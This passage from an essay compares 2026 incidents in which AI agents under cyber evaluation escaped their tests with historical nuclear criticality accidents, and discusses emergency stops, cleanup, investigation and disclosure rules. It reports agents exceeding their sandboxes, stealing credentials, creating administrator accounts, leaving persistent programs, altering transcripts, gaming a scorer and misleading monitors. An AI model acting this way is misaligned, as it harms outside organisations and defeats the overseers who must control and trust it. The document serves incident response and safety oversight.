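The agents shared their methods, so the misses would not be fully independent. But two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI detected agents misusing the package server in an earlier round of the evaluation and let that round continue. Better detection would not have helped if the person on call had again advised continuing.

The more important change is therefore a rule about what happens after an alert. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the people paged cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rightly makes pausing the default. On 27 June, responders would have had to show that the alert was false to let the activity continue, and their own findings showed that it was real.

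An hour is much better than the five and a half hours that passed on 19 July, when agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account while staff investigated. But it may still be too long. On 11 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials for all the other agents only 26 minutes after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data. Stopping a run can't replace a barrier that prevents harm if the harm happens faster than the stop, as it did with the scrams at White Sands.

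Software could pause the flagged run at once and leave people to decide whether to pause the others. Suppose a test has 20,000 runs and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Pausing each of those 20 runs for half an hour would lose ten hours of agent time in total, which is trivial in a test where single runs last for days. Pausing the whole test is much more disruptive, so it is reasonable to ask a person first, unless the flagged agent has contacted other agents or left its sandbox, in which case the software should pause everything. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

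Whoever answers the page needs a control that works and the authority to stop the test without asking a manager. OpenAI is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and is building tools that find and halt evaluations by task or by type of agent. The controls should not run on the machines they are meant to stop. By the evening of 19 July, agents had administrator control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research systems. Anyone trying to stop them from inside that group would have faced the same problem as the manager at the Kurchatov Institute, whose switch was in the room he could not enter. A control outside the test environment that cuts off its network and computing power would be the equivalent of the substation.

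### What is left running

A stop button that closes only the agents would not stop the programs they had started. METR describes agents that set up automatic processes to send information to the other agents after their own runs had finished. On Hugging Face's servers, agents had installed a program that kept fetching new instructions.

Material that agents leave behind can give others a way in after those agents have stopped. On 19 July, a week after most of the earlier agents in the attack had stopped, agents in a separate run, using a different research model, found key material that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. The new agents used it to regain the administrator access the earlier agents had obtained.

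During the cleanup, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages. They deleted the administrator account of 19 July about seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Outside the company, agents had used somebody else's account on a storage service to hold attack files and stolen credentials. In later updates to its first statement, OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that its agents had used in the incident, in addition to the attack on Hugging Face.

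The order of the steps matters, as it did at the Kurchatov Institute. Leftover programs can keep sending data if staff end the runs first, and staff may lose evidence if they start by resetting the machines. METR found that resets had removed parts of many transcripts. A safer order would be to cut the network connection, freeze the machines, copy their records, and only then end the runs. Staff can then cancel every password and key that the agents could have read, even those not known to have been used, and search outside services for accounts, files and programs. Tests should not restart until someone who did not do the cleanup has checked it.

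Testers can rehearse all of this without a dangerous model by using an ordinary script in place of the agent. The script creates an account, leaves a background program running, saves a file on an outside service that the testers own, and then triggers the alarm at a time the on-call staff do not know in advance. The testers measure how long the staff take to answer and to stop the test, and count how many of the planted items remain afterwards. They should repeat the exercise whenever the environment changes, because a change can disable an emergency stop that used to work, as happened with the lift at Los Alamos when someone added a second piece of uranium.

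## After an accident: response, investigation and publication

Going back too soon after evacuating a building or stopping a test can restart the accident. On 10 December 1968, a shift supervisor at Mayak survived a criticality accident almost unharmed, then returned to the room against orders and caused a larger excursion, which killed him.

### Mayak, December 1968

The building's basement held two large tanks for water-based solutions containing very little plutonium. Staff nearby were testing organic solvents for purifying plutonium. After changes to the pipework, some of this solvent had entered one of the tanks unnoticed and formed a plutonium-rich layer on top of the water.

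On the evening shift, a sample showed more plutonium in the tank than its limit allowed. The supervisor ordered two more samples, as the regulations required, but decided what to do before the results arrived. He had two operators draw the solvent through a hose into a glass bottle, then empty the bottle into a larger vessel whose shape was not safe for concentrated solution. The regulations prohibited both the improvised equipment and such a vessel. The solvent was dark brown, a sign of a high plutonium concentration, but the operators continued.

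At 22:35, an operator emptying the bottle for the second time saw a flash, felt a pulse of heat, dropped the bottle and ran. The alarm sounded, and everyone evacuated to an underground tunnel. The radiation control supervisor told the plant's managers, sent the operator for treatment, collected the film badges that recorded each person's dose, and warned everyone to stay out. At 23:50, instruments detected a weaker excursion in the empty room.

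The shift supervisor insisted on going back, and the radiation control supervisor resisted but finally went with him. Radiation rose as they approached the basement, and the radiation control supervisor forbade him to go further. The shift supervisor tricked his colleague into leaving and went in alone. Nobody saw what he did, but spilled solution near a floor drain suggests that he tried to move the vessel or pour out its contents. The excursion that followed produced about three times as many fissions as the first. He received about 2,450 rem and died about a month later. His badge, which his colleague had collected after the first excursion, had shown 0.44 rem. The operator who had held the bottle received about 700 rem and lost both legs and a hand, but was still alive 31 years later.

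Senior managers arrived at 00:45. They studied the documents and radiation readings and interviewed staff before making a plan. By 07:00, workers had moved the solution into safely shaped containers, using a portable pump and a hose with a long handle.

McLaughlin and colleagues attribute at least one death to a supervisor's "excessive concern" to bring a process back within its limits before management found out. They do not name the accident, but the description fits this one. The supervisor may have feared his managers' reaction more than the danger from the vessel. The reviewers therefore recommend policies that encourage people to report their own mistakes and that "err on the side of learning more, not punishing more".

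### Understanding before acting

McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that, except perhaps to save a life, nobody should go back in until specialists thoroughly understand how the accident is developing and somebody has approved the re-entry plan.

Mayak's own staff had followed such a rule three years earlier, when a vessel of dissolved waste went critical eleven times. They monitored the radiation from a building about 50 metres away and narrowed the source to two vessels. After the ninth excursion, they used remote controls to add a neutron absorber to one of them. A tenth excursion showed that they had picked the wrong vessel, but the mistake hurt nobody because they had acted from a distance. Two specially briefed operators then took turns to go in and open the other vessel, one for no more than 30 seconds and the other for no more than 60. When the radiation started to rise again, everyone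 waited for the eleventh excursion to pass. An engineer then went in for about 20 seconds and dropped a ball of cadmium foil into the vessel, which stopped the reaction.

At Windscale in England in 1970, the first explanation was wrong too. The solution passing through a vessel was too weak to go critical, so staff feared that a large deposit of solid plutonium had built up inside and that any disturbance could set it off. They cut a hole in the roof, looked in with fibre-optic equipment they had developed for the purpose, and found a layer of liquid solvent. It had been trapped there for months, perhaps two years, and had picked up plutonium from every batch that went through. Staff siphoned it out a little at a time and built a transparent model of the vessel to see how the liquids had mixed. Flushing the vessel immediately would have risked another excursion and washed away evidence of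 what caused the first.

After an AI incident, restarting the test or cleaning up before anyone knows what happened is the equivalent of going back too soon. OpenAI did both on 7 July 2026, when it rebuilt its package server and resumed its evaluations, and the agents had a new message board within a day. Cancelling stolen passwords and warning the organisation whose systems an agent has entered are like going back to save a life, and should not wait for a full explanation. The people affected may otherwise have no warning, because an intrusion doesn't set off an alarm throughout the building.

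Anthropic did reasonably well on both counts in July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began searching its records, and identified three incidents the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, except one it could not reach, and published its account on 30 July. Waiting over the weekend to notify them is hard to justify if an agent may have left a company's credentials exposed. AISI told GitHub, where its agents had been active, before it published. AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had approached.

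Investigators also need records from before the accident. At a fuel reprocessing plant in Idaho in 1978, a leaking valve slowly diluted a chemical that kept uranium from building up in one part of the process. A chart recorder could have revealed the leak, but it ran out of paper 18 days before the resulting accident and nobody refilled it. AI agents can also tamper with records. METR worked from a copy of the agents' message board that OpenAI made on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the machines running the board. METR thinks the agents probably altered nothing important, but cannot rule out that they did. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure, because models are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

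### How the nuclear field recorded its accidents

William Stratton, who compiled the first review of criticality accidents in 1967, was well placed to do so because he worked in the Los Alamos group that ran critical experiments and sat on a government committee on reactor safety. David Smith, also from the Los Alamos group, revised the review in 1989.

The 2000 edition took almost eight years and depended on cooperation with Russian laboratories that began only after the Cold War. The American authors questioned their Russian visitors for hours in the evenings, after a full day's work, and gave them a meal in return. Gennadiy Starodubtsev of Mayak came back for a second four-hour session because he wanted the account of his plant's seven accidents to be right. The new edition also removed a Soviet reactor accident that earlier editions had listed as occurring in "1953 or 1954", because the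 Russian experts helped to establish that the original source referred to some other radiation exposure.

Experimenters and plant specialists turned experience into rules, producing the first *Nuclear Safety Guide* in 1957. The first American national standards followed in the mid-1960s. Managers paid for specialists to support the people running the plants. In 1980, Los Alamos moved responsibility for criticality safety from the experimenters to a separate group in its health and safety organisation, and Smith became the group's first head.

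### How much of the fall publication explains

Plant accidents fell from about one a year in each country around 1960 to about one in ten years, but the dates do not fit well with Stratton's review being the cause. The United States had six plant accidents between June 1958 and July 1964, then none until 1978, and the review came out after the sixth.

The gap before 1967 could have been luck. If accidents happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in t years is

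P(no accident) = e^(−λt)

If accidents happened at an average rate of one a year, the chance of having none from July 1964 to the start of 1967, a period of 2.4 years, would be about 9%. The chance of having none from July 1964 to October 1978 would be less than one in a million. We can therefore be confident that the rate fell, but less confident that it had already fallen when the review appeared.

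The Soviet record is stronger evidence against crediting the review with most of the decline in accidents. Soviet plants had nine accidents from April 1957 to December 1965 and only three more by the end of the century. The review included none of these accidents until 2000, and better equipment is a more direct explanation. Before the first Soviet accident, nearly all the process vessels had unsafe shapes, chosen to maximise production. By 1968, plants had replaced more than 95% of them.

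Publication in a wider sense, including guides and standards, probably helped. McLaughlin and colleagues think the fall in accidents came from both these new rules and more attention from senior managers. But all seven American plant accidents happened after the first *Nuclear Safety Guide* came out, so publishing advice was not enough alone. The amount of work also matters, because a count of accidents per year doesn't adjust for how much material the plants were handling, and most of the accidents happened at the height of the Cold War, when managers gave production the highest priority.

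The 1978 accident in Idaho, the plant's third, shows how a written lesson can fail to reach the people who need it. A 1974 safety analysis had identified the danger of the diluted chemical, though it wrongly assumed that an accident would require another failure as well. The procedure in force at the time required staff to take a sample that would have revealed the dilution, but the copy on the plant floor was an older version without that step. The operators also had much less experience than the operators of two years earlier.

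### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Publication had a quicker and more visible effect in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to start its own search two days later. Most of the year's other cases were also found because someone searched or asked.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face found an intruder, and OpenAI later recognised its own agents | 16 July, and OpenAI's part on 21 July |
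| Three Claude intrusions | From April | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| A fourth Claude intrusion | January | Anthropic found transcripts it had missed while collecting others for METR | September |
| AISI's tests | Late July | AISI's security monitoring raised an alert | Early August |
| Gemini intrusions at three companies | May | Google knew in July, and the Wall Street Journal asked about them later | 18 September |
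| OpenAI agents at RubyGems, a public software library | May | Outside researchers investigated | September |
| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic found and reported it about two months later | October |

The AISI case is the only one in the table that the tester's own monitoring detected within days. Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay over the false tip "unacceptable".

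According to Willison, Google thought its case did not warrant disclosure because the model had not harmed the companies and had ended each intrusion once it identified the target as real. The same reasoning would have excluded most laboratory accidents from the nuclear review, since 30 of the 38 accidents in reactors and critical experiments killed nobody. Reporting that a model stopped could also help other developers investigate why theirs did not.

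The January intrusion, the later Claude intrusions and Google's all happened in tests that Irregular had built or run. If anyone had noticed and announced the first, the others might not have happened. Irregular was best placed to see what the cases had in common, but it withheld its own account until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. It says it waited out of respect for their disclosure processes, which is understandable for a contractor but a poor way to warn the rest of the industry.

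Companies also have to search well. Anthropic's July search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search, looked for signs such as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that this flagged. It found no other cases as serious. Starting from network activity was wise, because a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read this reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because they too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

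### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack while its own inquiry was still going on. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' takeover of part of its research systems on 19 July. The investigation also did not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or whether its planned fixes would work.

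OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts.

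The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either. Restricting access to such a model is a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from doing reruns. Anthropic learned much about its own incidents from reruns of that kind.

Critics objected that the team was too small, that its scope was too narrow, and that the team had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They also argued that an investigation is not independent if the company can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Some wanted the investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as American air-accident investigators.

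METR had conceded part of this in a footnote. It depends on good relations with the companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. It regards the exercise as an excellent precedent, and says it could not have analysed so much data in the time without AI.

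The criticism of the scope seems to me the most serious, because an accident investigation should explain why the accident happened and whether the remedy will work, and the agreement excluded both. But OpenAI became more open as the work went on. The first two visits used about 285 transcripts, and the third added a set of 1,196, some of which overlapped with the earlier ones. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, readers would have had a much less reliable account and couldn't have known that.

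METR had already described a fuller inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first report to give the public the basic facts sooner.

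Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this. It runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permits employees to share confidential information. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but both sides must agree to an extension, so a company that disliked the early findings could still let the agreement expire.

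### Legal deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a limit of 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

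SB 53 can apply to a model under test, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if this causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to bring out such deception.

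Most of the 2026 incidents appear to fall outside this definition. The Claude intrusions injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The OpenAI case is arguable. Its agents defeated the company's controls and altered some of their own transcripts. The test was of hacking, not deception, so the exception might not apply. But METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as deceiving the developer. AISI and Irregular would have had no duty to report, since the law applies to those who train the models. New York based its final law largely on California's, so it probably has similar gaps.

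The deadlines also start only when a company knows about an incident, as The Next Web points out, so a developer that never checks its records would never miss one. For the Claude intrusion in January, a 15-day limit would not have started until August. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to check each test for contact with outside systems within a fixed time after it ends.

OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model circumvents security controls. That requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but perhaps not the Claude intrusions, in which the models used a connection that somebody had left open. A duty to report based on which systems the model reached would cover both.

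### What a shared accident review would need

AI has no equivalent of Stratton's review, although METR made a start in May 2026 with a report on 44 incidents at four companies. The obstacle is partly that each AI developer decides for itself what to count as an incident, whereas a criticality accident has a physical test, whether k passed 1. The three best-known rates from 2026 illustrate the problem.

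| | AISI | Anthropic's July review | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 19 in 122 | 6 in 141,006 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| What it counts | Unsanctioned actions, successful or not | Runs that broke into a real organisation | Incidents in which models acted on real systems |
| Out of how many | Runs of one evaluation | Runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access | Advanced simulations for several customers |
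| Internet access | Open by design | Open by mistake in an unknown share of runs | Open by mistake in some environments |

The 19 actions came from ten of the 122 runs, so the rate of bad runs was 8.2%. Anthropic's figure is 0.0043%, which makes AISI's rate look about 1,900 times as high. If, for example, only 1% of Anthropic's runs had a working connection, the ratio would shrink to about 19.

Changing the definition could reverse the comparison. AISI counted fake identities and malicious messages but reported no break-ins to organisations like those Anthropic described, so its count might be zero under Anthropic's definition. A count of zero would not show that AISI's tests were safer, because with no cases in 122 independent runs the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. The models also differed, since Mythos 5 caused nearly all the incidents at AISI, while Anthropic's total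 covers a range of Claude models.

A shared review would need to assign each event a defined level, such as a blocked attempt to leave the sandbox, contact with a real system, an unauthorised action, access gained, or harm done. Anthropic could supply a count of blocked attempts with little extra work, because it now has a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

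Compilers would also have to count actions, runs and causes separately. According to Irregular, several companies disclosed the same fault, so adding up their announcements would count it several times. Counting only the fault would hide how many organisations it affected.

So that accident rates can be calculated, each developer would report how many runs it did with each model, how long they lasted, how many agents could communicate with each other, which safeguards were off, and whether the agents could reach the internet. The nuclear reviewers counted accidents without a matching count of experiments. AI developers could do better because their software already logs every run, but they would also need to test each connection rather than copy its intended setting.

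Companies will reasonably want to keep some details private, because a transcript can reveal a victim's weaknesses or a working method of attack. Irregular proposes that companies agree in advance on how to share transcripts, which would avoid negotiating terms during an emergency. The compilers could then see the full record and publish the causes without the attack methods. From 2027 California will publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports it receives. The summary will be useful only if it includes enough detail about causes for other testers to check for the same faults.

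The people compiling a review of AI incidents should not depend on AI companies for money or future access. Two American government agencies funded the 2000 nuclear review, which thanks the officials responsible for not micromanaging it. That review included the 1968 Mayak accident more than 30 years after it happened. A review of AI incidents could not wait that long, because developers replace their models within months. It would have to publish early findings and correct them later, as Anthropic did when it withdrew in September the explanation it had published in July.
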